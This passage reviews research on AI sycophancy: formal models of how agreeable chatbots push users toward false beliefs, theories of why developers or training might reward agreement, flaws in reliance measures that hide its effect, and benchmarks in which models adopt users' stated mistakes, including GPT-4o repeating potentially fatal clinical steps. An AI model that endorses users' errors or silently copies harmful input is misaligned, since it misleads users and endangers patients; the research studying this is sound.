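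A bot that made up random claims also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every value of π. The random bot's errors don't depend on the user's opinion, so they don't build on one another.

Forbidding false claims helped but did not solve the problem. A factual sycophant can only choose which of its two facts to mention, but this choice gives it considerable influence. If the user states the false answer, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, compared with a 40% chance for a randomly chosen fact. With these numbers, a bot that always picks a fact supporting the user's answer when it has one sends more misleading than accurate messages once the user's confidence in the true answer falls below about 29%. The conversation tends to lead the user toward the truth above that point and away from it below.

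Chandra and colleagues start every user at 50% belief in the truth, and note that a stronger initial belief in it makes disaster rarer. This matters for users who start out wrong, because one who began at 20% would already lean toward the false belief. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) finds a similar split using dynamical systems. In its model, the user's opinion can settle into either of two stable interpretations, one of them delusional.

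Informed users in the simulations knew how the bot worked but had to estimate how sycophantic it was as they went. They did far better. At high values of π, they noticed that the bot kept agreeing, discounted what it told them, and mostly stayed undecided. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, the bot was informative enough to be worth listening to, and they still reached false certainty significantly more often than with an impartial bot. When the bot was also restricted to true facts, the increase was significant from π = 0.2 upward. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing false ones.

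Bayesian updating guarantees that these failures are rare among informed users. Someone who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the source can reach 99% certainty in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they consider possible. The paper reasonably argues that small increases still add up across a billion users, but that argument concerns rare disasters. The typical informed user instead loses the chance to learn the answer.

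### Users who expect slant and correct for it

Conlon and Schwardmann reach a much more reassuring conclusion with a model meant to explain why their sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Two users want to estimate the same quantity, and one starts with a higher estimate than the other. The assistant has its own noisy estimate and must trade off pleasing the user against accurately representing what it knows. Its best compromise is to report its estimate plus a fixed slant β in the direction of the user's leaning.

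The user doesn't know the exact slant but does know its average, β̄. So the user subtracts β̄ from whatever the assistant reports and then takes a weighted average of the result and their own initial estimate. If *w* is the weight on the advice and Δμ the initial gap between the two users, the gap changes by:

*w* [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

For example, one worker thinks a tax bill is $12,500, another thinks it is $8,500, and the assistant estimates $10,500. Both workers know that the assistant usually shifts its answers $1,000 toward the user's estimate, and both give its advice a weight of one half. It tells them $11,500 and $9,500. Each corrects for the shift, recovers the $10,500 estimate, and moves halfway toward it, so they finish at $11,500 and $9,500. The gap between them halves, as it would have with an honest assistant.

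If the assistant shades its advice by $2,000 when the workers expect $1,000, they finish at $12,000 and $9,000, and the gap shrinks by only a quarter. The result is the same if it shades by $1,000 and naive workers expect no shading, because only unexpected sycophancy matters in this model. Conlon and Schwardmann link the naive case to their finding that choices converged less among people who seldom use AI.

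Even for naive users, the gap between estimates is hard to widen here. It widens only if the assistant's two messages are further apart than the users' starting points. An assistant that repeats each worker's figure leaves the gap unchanged. To widen it, the assistant would have to tell the worker who starts at $12,500 something like $13,000. This matches the earlier result that agreement alone can't push accuracy below *p*.

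Users learn less from advice when its slant is unpredictable, because the less certain they are about β, the less weight they put on the advice.

### Where the models part

Batista and Griffiths assume that users don't suspect any slant in the advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann assume that users correctly estimate the average slant. Real users presumably fall somewhere in between, and probably differ by experience and topic.

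But users' knowledge of the sycophancy doesn't fully explain why the models differ, because the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' model understand the bot's strategy completely and still learn less. The more important difference is whether users can undo the slant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the assistant adds something to its estimate, and the user can subtract it. In the two-option model, the assistant replaces its answer with the user's, which leaves nothing to subtract. A user who knows that *s* is 0.8 and always switches after a disagreement ends up at 65%, compared with 85% under the same policy with a candid assistant. Knowing about the sycophancy protects this user from false confidence but doesn't restore the corrections that the assistant withheld.

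Which model fits depends on the conversation. If the worker asks whether $12,500 sounds right and the assistant replies "yes", the worker can't tell what the assistant would have answered on its own. If the assistant praises the worker's reasoning but then walks through the brackets anyway, a worker who ignores the praise can recover nearly all the information in that answer. Users can probably recover more from long replies that mention several considerations than from short verdicts.

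The models also omit different things. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a user without advice acts on their initial estimate. Because no one rechecks anything, the assistant cannot displace rechecking, and this omission accounts for some of the model's reassuring result. Chandra and colleagues likewise give their users no source of evidence besides the bot, which may make sycophancy look more harmful than it is, since a real person can ask a friend or read a tax form. Only the models that include checking can be used to assess whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice.

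### Why an adviser would agree in the first place

The discussion so far takes the accommodation rate as given. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), an economics paper, offers an account of where it might come from. It shows that a firm can create conformity simply by trying to get its employees to work hard.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number, and an employee can get a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing it with their own rougher estimate. Paying the employee more for being closer to the boss's estimate rewards effort, because careful work tends to produce an estimate closer to the truth, and so closer to the boss's. But it also rewards guessing what the boss thinks and adjusting the report toward it.

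In Prendergast's model, the boss doesn't want flattery and is worse off for it. He found that firms may do best to give up incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Training an AI on human ratings creates much the same problem. A rater who can't check a tax calculation can judge it by little except whether the answer matches their own, so training can reward agreement even if every rater wants accuracy.

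In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) derive sycophancy without assuming any reward for agreement. In their setup, a company's AI model is less reliable on some topics than the company advertises. Users can't tell which topics those are, and the company wants the model to look equally good on all of them.

In this analysis, if users check every answer equally often, the company has its model disagree with them too much. An adviser with weak evidence should stay close to what the user already believed, while one with strong evidence can move further away. A company that wants its weak model to pass for a strong one therefore has it exaggerate how far the user's belief is from the truth. This happens even if users check every answer.

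When users check surprising answers more than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy can switch from exaggerating the model's disagreement with the user to understating it. A check tends to expose a weaker model, so answers near the user's own view become safer to give. In one numerical case, the model is far weaker on the topic at hand than advertised. If the chance of a check is a constant 25%, the company does best by placing every answer about 19% further from the user's view than the model's honest estimate. If the chance instead rises from zero for an unsurprising answer toward 25% for a surprising one, the company does best by shifting about 85% of the model's estimates toward the user's view.

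The model assumes that a company sets its reporting policy deliberately and cares only about looking reliable. Cheng and Reshidi offer no evidence that any company trains its assistant this way. But the checking habit they describe is natural, and it is close to the one that caused the harm in the worked example. People who check less when an assistant agrees with them miss errors they would otherwise have caught, and they also give its maker a reason to have it agree more often.

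## Measuring reliance when the human judges first

Most experiments that record a first judgment follow the same procedure. Participants study the problem alone, answer it, and often rate their confidence. Then they see the advice and answer again, free to keep or change their first answer. Psychologists developed this procedure, called the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another. The "judge" is the person who makes the final decision. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), experiments with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020.

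In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features highlighted in the explanation to prove they had read it. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

Suppose a worker settled on $12,500 after an assistant said $12,500. If researchers recorded only that final answer, they couldn't tell whether the assistant persuaded the worker or the worker had thought so all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make this objection to studies that measure appropriate reliance by counting how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Appropriate reliance requires both, but the count can't separate people who recognized good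 advice from people who happened to agree with it.

### What the common measures count

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) had 249 people answer multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The study used five measures that recur throughout this research. The melanoma counts from the start of this report give a value for each measure.

| Measure | Formula | Melanoma study |
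|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 1,189 / 1,508 = 79% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advised answer ÷ initial disagreements | 263 / 505 = 52% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final decisions following an initial disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 281 / 505 = 56% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers changed to the right advised answer ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 199 / 359 = 55% |
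| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 82 / 146 = 56% |

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR as a pair because either one alone is easy to maximize. Someone who always switches to the AI's advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Raising both requires some ability to tell good advice from bad.

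In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the selected reviews. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR hardly changed (72% and 69%). The rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance, but the result shows how using both measures can help distinguish better use of advice from greater deference, which should have lowered RSR.

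*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same two ratios to advice from language models and combines them by dividing RAIR by 1 − RSR. A result of 1 means that people accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. The result for the melanoma physicians is about 1.3, which is not much better.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. If a worker answers $12,500 and the AI then says $8,000, the switch fraction includes the disagreement, but RAIR and RSR exclude it because neither answer was right.

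For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the worker starts at $12,500, hears $10,500 and settles on $11,500, they have moved $1,000 across a $2,000 gap, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. It is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they go past it.

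Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used a variant that can't leave the range. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Their formula divides the distance the person moved by that distance plus whatever still separates them from the advice:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

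When the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice, this formula gives the ordinary weight of advice. Outside that range, it can mislead. A pathologist who starts at 40%, hears 50% and drops to 30% has moved away from the AI's advice, yet the formula gives 10 / (20 + 10), or 0.33, as if they had moved a third of the way toward it.

Rosbach and colleagues also warn against using the distance between final estimates and advice to test whether people favor advice close to their own view. That distance is smaller when the advice was near to begin with, but this would be true even if people gave all advice the same weight. If everyone always moved 40% of the way to the advice, a 10-point gap would shrink to 6 points and a 30-point gap to 18. The researchers therefore estimated the weights separately for near and distant advice, and found that near advice did carry more weight.

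### How agreement drops out of the count

Apart from the agreement fraction, all five measures in the table cover only decisions where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the melanoma study, they leave out 1,003 of the 1,508 decisions, including all 150 false confirmations.

Schemmer and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where the AI's advice matches the person's initial answer. Nobody can tell whether a person who keeps the shared answer relied on the AI or on themselves, and a person who abandons it has relied on neither. These reasons are sound for a study of how people respond to disagreement, but the exclusion becomes a problem when the adviser's behavior affects how many disagreements there are.

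The previous section's worked example shows how much can go missing. In it, users start out right in 600 of 1,000 decisions, the assistant's own answers are right 85% of the time, and users switch in 70% of disagreements. The independent adviser below never accommodates, and the sycophantic one has an accommodation rate of 80%.

| | Independent adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Useful disagreements (user wrong, advice right) | 340 | 68 |
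| Harmful disagreements (user right, advice wrong) | 90 | 18 |
| Agreements | 570 | 914 |
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| RSR | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Switch fraction | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 62% | 62% |
| Agreement fraction | 87% | 97% |
| Final accuracy | 77.5% | 63.5% |

Final accuracy falls by 14 points, but the four measures that start from disagreement don't change. Each is a proportion of the disagreements that occurred, and sycophancy has removed the same share, four-fifths, of the useful and harmful ones. The agreement fraction rises, which a developer might welcome as a sign of greater trust.

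RAIR can even improve when a sycophantic assistant corrects fewer mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 disagreements from 27 participants and found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). If half of the 340 useful disagreements involve confident users, who switch 50% of the time, and half involve hesitant users, who switch 90% of the time, there are 238 corrections and RAIR is 0.70. If the assistant instead gives way to everyone who sounds confident, only the 170 disagreements with hesitant users remain. RAIR then rises to 0.90, even though corrections fall to 153.

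Weight of advice has a similar gap, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero when the assistant repeats the worker's $12,500 and the worker keeps it. Suppose a sycophantic assistant does this to eight workers out of ten and tells the other two $10,500, and they move halfway. Dropping the undefined cases gives an average weight of 0.5, the same as if all ten had heard $10,500 and moved halfway. Entering them as zeros gives 0.1, which suggests that the workers resisted correction, though eight of them received none. The pathology variant is also undefined if the worker keeps the shared answer. If the worker switches to any other number, however accurate, the variant equals 0.5, which counts as half-reliance on advice the worker rejected.

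Some older measures do detect the change. One is the share of wrong advice that people end up following, including advice that matches what they already thought, which rises from 82% to 98% in the example. But this rise looks like a fault in the users, who respond to disagreement in the same way under both advisers. The accuracy of the advice users received drops from 85% to 65%, which shows more clearly that the fault lies with the adviser.

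### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a different problem with the usual measures, which score people on how each case happened to turn out. The independent adviser above is right in 79% of disagreements, so a user who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones should accept all of them. That user would score 0 on RSR but be right 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for users in the example.

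Their framework compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given everything visible in the case, but must choose one of the two.

The baseline is the score from always keeping the user's answer or always following the AI, whichever is higher. For the independent adviser, this is 850 right decisions out of 1,000. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses case by case. If the cases contain good enough clues, it includes every decision that either the user or the adviser got right. They are both wrong in 60 cases, so the benchmark is 940. (When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, the true benchmark is hard to estimate, so Guo and colleagues use a figure like this one as an upper bound and group similar cases to get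 a lower bound.) The difference of 90 is the most that combining the two sources could add to following the better one.

Participants can fall short of the benchmark by accepting the AI's answer too often or too seldom, or by accepting it in the wrong cases. To separate these, the framework calculates the best score available to someone who accepts the AI's answer exactly as often as the participants did, but always in the most promising cases. The users in the example switch in 301 of 430 disagreements. If all 301 switches had gone to cases where the adviser was right, 901 decisions would have been right. So:

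reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the participants' switching rate) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (best score at the participants' switching rate − actual score) / possible gain

| Right decisions per 1,000 | Independent adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 850 | 650 |
| Benchmark | 940 | 668 |
| Possible gain | 90 | 18 |
| Best score at the users' switching rate | 901 | 660.2 |
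| Actual score | 775 | 635 |
| Reliance loss | 39 / 90 = 0.43 | 7.8 / 18 = 0.43 |
| Discrimination loss | 126 / 90 = 1.40 | 25.2 / 18 = 1.40 |

For an ordinary adviser, this is an improvement. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. People did rely on it too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Help in spotting its weak answers might therefore have improved their performance much more than a general warning to trust it less, which would have made little difference.

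Neither loss measures information missing from the advice. As fractions, both losses are identical for the two advisers. Counted in decisions, they shrink from 165 to 33 under the sycophantic adviser, so its users appear to make better use of the information they have. In a sense they do, because they have so little to use. The damage appears only in the benchmark, which falls from 940 to 668. Researchers who tested both advisers on the same cases could see this drop, but those who tested only the sycophantic one would have no reason to think 668 was low.

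A later framework measures the missing part directly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value that a source of information adds to decisions someone has already made. Applied to AI advice, it is

added value = *R*(first decisions and advice) − *R*(first decisions)

where *R* is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only what is in the brackets. If the two answers in the example are equally common, someone who sees only the users' first decisions can get 60% right. Adding the independent adviser's answers raises this to 85%, and adding the sycophantic adviser's raises it to 65%. The advice is therefore worth 25 points or 5 points. An assistant that always agreed would be worth nothing, however competent it was. The paper also reports an experiment in which people improved more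 over working alone when the AI had more of this complementary information, so the quantity seems to matter in practice and not just for ideal reasoners.

The calculation has to use the advice participants actually received, because both advisers would score 85% on neutral questions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related point that an AI's standalone accuracy can improve through gains on matters the human already understood, while adding almost nothing to the joint decision.

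### What researchers currently measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used behavioral measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty of them asked participants for an answer before showing advice, so the data for a fuller account usually exist.

Sixteen studies reported final accuracy and thirteen reported over-reliance. RAIR appeared in ten and RSR in nine, the agreement and switch fractions in eight each, accuracy after disagreement in five, and weight of advice in one. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field hasn't settled on common measures. Their own review illustrates the problem. Its table of outcomes classes a shared error that survives as over-reliance in the traditional sense, whereas its formula for over-reliance counts only right answers that people change to wrong ones. (The appendix also prints the weight-of-advice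 fraction upside down.)

The same table marks all four agreement outcomes "N/A" for RAIR and RSR. A less common scheme, which two of the studies used, names all eight outcomes. It uses "detrimental reliance" for false confirmation, where the AI agrees with the human's wrong answer and the human keeps it.

Leaving out cases where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer probably did little harm in most of these experiments. The AI models in the review are largely classifiers that take a loan application or a photograph of a bird as input and have no access to that answer. Seven studies simulated the AI altogether. In either case, agreement can only be a coincidence. A chatbot's reply can depend on whatever the user types, so leaving out agreement can hide most of its effect. Raees and Papangelis call for new measures for generative AI, mainly because its outputs often have no single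 right answer and people can adopt them in part. They also list users' ability to contest or change the AI's advice as a neglected subject. This is closer to sycophancy, but they have in mind users who change the advice on purpose.

Another weakness is that 20 of the 22 studies used crowd workers or other laypeople, often on tasks they had no experience with. People guessing at an unfamiliar task have little conviction in their first answer, and may give it up much more easily than a physician would give up a diagnosis.

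### Whether asking for an answer changes the answer

Deciding first can itself reduce over-reliance, as described earlier, so experiments that always ask participants for their own judgment before showing them advice may underestimate how readily people accept advice when they aren't asked to judge first.

Guo and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence from their reanalysis of an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction with the case, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people judge which AI predictions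 to rely on.

This matters less for people who bring an assistant a view they already hold, since the experimenter didn't create it. But writing an answer down may still make them more committed to it, or more likely to include it in the prompt. A study can check for both by skipping the first question for a random subset of participants. Comparing their final accuracy with everyone else's shows how being asked affected accuracy, even though the study can't tell which of them started out right or wrong.

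The AI can also start to influence people's first answers partway through a session. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people repeatedly diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, flu or dengue fever, and one version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases. After registering their plan, the researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice, so they added trial number to the analysis. A participant who has learned to answer like the AI will agree with it more often before seeing its advice, and RAIR and RSR exclude those cases.

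Rosbach and colleagues avoided this by collecting every unaided estimate in a separate session two weeks earlier, as the melanoma study did with its diagnoses. Participants are then unlikely to feel bound by their earlier answers. But any change between sessions then reflects two weeks of ordinary inconsistency as well as the effect of the advice. Researchers could estimate how much of the change is inconsistency by having another group repeat the task without AI.

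### What a study should report

Studies of sycophancy need to show what the assistant did with people's first answers as well as what people did with its advice. Two endorsement rates cover the assistant: how often it backed right first answers and how often it backed wrong ones. For the people, the essential figures are the share of wrong starts that ended right and the share of right starts that ended wrong, each with the same share from a no-AI control. In the worked example, where people alone repair 20% of their errors and spoil nothing, the report would look like this:

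| | Independent adviser | Sycophantic adviser | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answers endorsed | 85% | 97% | – |
| Wrong first answers endorsed | 15% | 83% | – |
| Wrong starts corrected | 59.5% | 11.9% | 20% |
| Right starts spoiled | 10.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 77.5% | 63.5% | 68% |

The two advisers, identical on RAIR and RSR, now look nothing alike.

By the same measure, physicians in the melanoma study corrected 43% of their initially wrong judgments and changed 12% of their initially correct ones to wrong ones, but the study had no control group for comparison.

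The shares should cover everyone who began wrong or began right, including people the assistant never contradicted. Participants answer before the assistant does anything, so random assignment makes the people who began wrong similar across groups, and comparing them is fair. RAIR includes only people who heard a disagreement. The assistant's behavior determines who those people are, so they can differ from one assistant to another, as the example with confident and hesitant users showed. The control group needs the same first question, the same chance to revise and about as much time.

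To separate sycophancy from ordinary error, researchers need the assistant's answers to the same cases when the user states no view. They also need a category for chat replies that neither endorse nor contradict the user's mistake, such as a polished letter that still contains the wrong figure.

For numerical tasks, the equivalent measures are the average errors of the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate, again with a control group. These averages can still be calculated when the advice repeats the first estimate.

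Confidence is worth recording both times because a false confirmation usually leaves the answer unchanged, so any effect has to appear in other measures. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Researchers could test for this by logging how often participants reopen the tax table or return to the image after the assistant agrees, and comparing that with how often the control group does so.

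## Tests of how often models endorse a user's stated mistake

Most tests of sycophancy involve no human participants. Researchers repeat the earlier tax test with many questions that have known answers. They ask a model each question twice, first neutrally and then with a wrong answer attributed to the user. The drop in accuracy measures how much the user's mistake affects the model's answers.

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, ran this test with an imaginary student on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The control prompt contained only the question. The other prompts began with a suggested answer, such as "Is it C?", or with two options the student was deciding between. Five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families answered every version.

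GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest of the five models, got 68% of the questions right without a hint. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. At those extremes, it was about 83% accurate for students who already had the answer and about 53% accurate for students who needed correcting. The gap between these two groups was about 8 points for GPT-4o. It was wider for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o, although GPT-4.1 is generally more capable and came out nearly a year later.

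Some of this could be noise from the change of wording, but noise would often move the model toward options the student hadn't mentioned. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an answer the student had mentioned 18.8% of the time and to another answer only 2.8% of the time.

The rates in different papers are hard to compare because researchers count differently. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, propose each wrong option in turn and average the results. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a question if any one wrong opinion changes the answer. If a question has three wrong options and the model gives in to only one, the question adds a third of a point to the first score and one point to the second.

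Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on yes-or-no questions with the user's wrong belief attached. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 9.2 points where the right answer was yes and rose by 7.1 where it was no. Qwen and Doubao showed the same pattern. The models seem to have leaned toward "no" whatever the user believed, which would barely change their overall accuracy.

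### Why pushback is a different test

Many sycophancy tests measure how often models back down when a user objects to their answer. For example, the worker asks for the total, is told $10,500 and replies, "Are you sure? I get $12,500." The case that matters for people who start out wrong is the worker who opens with $12,500, because that worker may never see the right figure.

How often models give in to pushback varies widely between studies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten models reversed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, nine kinds of user challenged correct treatment advice from five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, and only 7.1% of the responses were sycophantic. The rate ranged from 2.4% to 15.3% depending on the model, and from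 1.7% to 19.3% depending on the kind of user, with medical students at the top. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, found that ten models gave up answers to clear multiple-choice questions more easily than answers to ambiguous diagnostic cases.

A model that rarely gives way when a user objects to its answer may still adopt a mistake the user states first. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions. The models gave way 61.75% of the time when the objection came before any answer and 56.52% when it came afterward. Those rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure how often the models endorsed mistakes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that this benchmark varies the timing and the strength of the objection together. Shapira,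 Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide better evidence because they used the same questions and the same wrong suggestions before and after the model's answer. The two adoption rates had a correlation of 0.49, so the tests measure related but distinct tendencies.

### Which mistakes pull hardest

One of the largest drops in accuracy comes from orthopaedics. Perry, Kalva and colleagues gave exam questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two models current in 2025. According to RYOrtho, a trade publication, the models got 78% right without a hint and 48% right with a wrong one. The same report's 52% "sycophancy error rate" seems to include every wrong answer after a wrong hint, even on questions the models would have missed anyway, so the fall from 78% to 48% is a better measure of the hints' effect.

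Correct hints did not improve these models' accuracy, which was 71% with them and 78% without hints, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the models were simply deferring to the user, correct hints should have raised accuracy, as they did for Arvin's models. The sample may have been small, or hints of any kind may have disturbed the answers, in which case sycophancy does not explain all of the 30-point drop.

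Perry and colleagues also planted false information in abstracts of well-known orthopaedic papers. The models corrected distorted statistics 97% of the time but repeated false attributions 99% of the time. A model that reliably catches errors in the main result may therefore still fail to warn a user who has a side detail wrong.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, chose problems with a tempting wrong answer. One is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle in which three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another and reveals the ordinary sheep. The contestant should stay, with a two-in-three chance of winning, because the host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant had picked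 the valuable one, but had only an even chance of doing so if the contestant had picked the car. Several models said to switch, which is the correct answer to the standard puzzle.

The paper, from June 2026, tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning, among them ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4. On 20 counterintuitive problems they averaged 59% without a hint. Avena and colleagues then added the user's opinion in three forms:

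| What the user offered | Average fall in accuracy, relative to no hint |
|---|---|
| A wrong number that human intuition tends to produce | 11% |
| The same number with a fallacious argument written by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong answer and argument that another model had produced | 34% |

These are relative falls, so the last one would take a model from 59% to about 39%. Every model was affected. The test used only twenty problems, and each borrowed argument came from the best-performing model that had got that problem wrong, so the arguments were presumably about as persuasive as wrong arguments get. But a user who asks a second chatbot to check a first chatbot's mistaken answer is in the same position, like the worker who got $8,000 on Monday and asked again on Tuesday.

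Models can also defer more to a mistaken user who claims expertise. Christophe and colleagues appended "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong option to medical exam questions. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, and by 19.8 points when the user also claimed to be a medical expert. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 7.5 and 19.3 points, and GPT-4o's by only 2.4 and 4.4. GPT-4o's small losses contrast with its poor results in orthopaedics, which suggests that a model's score on one of these tests is a poor predictor of its score on another.

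### When the clinician's input helps

In the tests so far, the user says something false about a question with a short answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested models in a way closer to how a physician might use a chatbot. They took 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2024 and January 2026 and cut each one off before any discussion of the answer. The models had to return a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps.

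Each model worked on each case 20 times in each of three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and the case with misleading input. The expert's list included the correct diagnosis. For the misleading version, the researchers deleted that diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might suggest. They instructed the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. They tested 21 variants of eight models, several of them at different reasoning settings: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and Llama-3.3-70B.

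Expert input made all 21 model variants more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Misleading input made them less likely to list it, by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21. GPT-4o had the largest drop, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

As Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, a model could gain from the expert's list just by copying it. The misleading list left out the right diagnosis but didn't single out a wrong one, so it put less pressure on the model than "I think the answer is C" would. The results therefore don't show that sensitivity to the clinician does four times as much good as harm.

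An expert who has already listed the correct diagnosis doesn't learn it from a model that repeats it. The expert can still benefit if the model picks it out from the alternatives, and expert input did make all 21 variants more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. A model's sensitivity to user input also spares clinicians who are right some wrong advice. Neither benefit reaches a clinician whose list lacks the correct diagnosis.

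The misleading next steps are more worrying. Of the steps that clinicians rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once over 20 runs, and 30% in more than half of the runs. Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11% at least once. The clinician might not recognize these as their own suggestions, because the model presents them as part of an independent analysis. Lopez and colleagues therefore distinguish this silent copying from sycophancy. Under a definition based on behavior, it counts as sycophancy, and it is probably the more dangerous form because it is harder to notice than open agreement.

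To test whether real clinicians' input had the same effect, the researchers used 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps that 28 clinicians had written for six cases in the earlier study by Everett and colleagues. They tested only GPT-4o on these. Its list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 8.3% of runs without the clinician's input and in 79.4% of runs with it. The clinician had missed the correct diagnosis in 25 of the 92 sets, and the effects on accuracy resembled those in the journal cases.

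A further experiment put the models under pressure after they had chosen a diagnosis. When a model was wrong, a clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. When it was right, a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. This is pushback, but it shows that the willingness to accept corrections and the willingness to accept errors tend to go together:

| Model | Points lost after misleading input | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
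|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | 1.7 to 4.4 | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |

GPT-5 without reasoning accepts wrong arguments about seven times as often as GPT-5 with reasoning, but it also accepts about three times as many corrections. At these rates, the version without reasoning would reach more correct diagnoses wherever the clinician is right in more than about 40% of the disagreements. For a clinician who starts out wrong, the relevant figures are in the last column, where the models that change their answers less often do far better.

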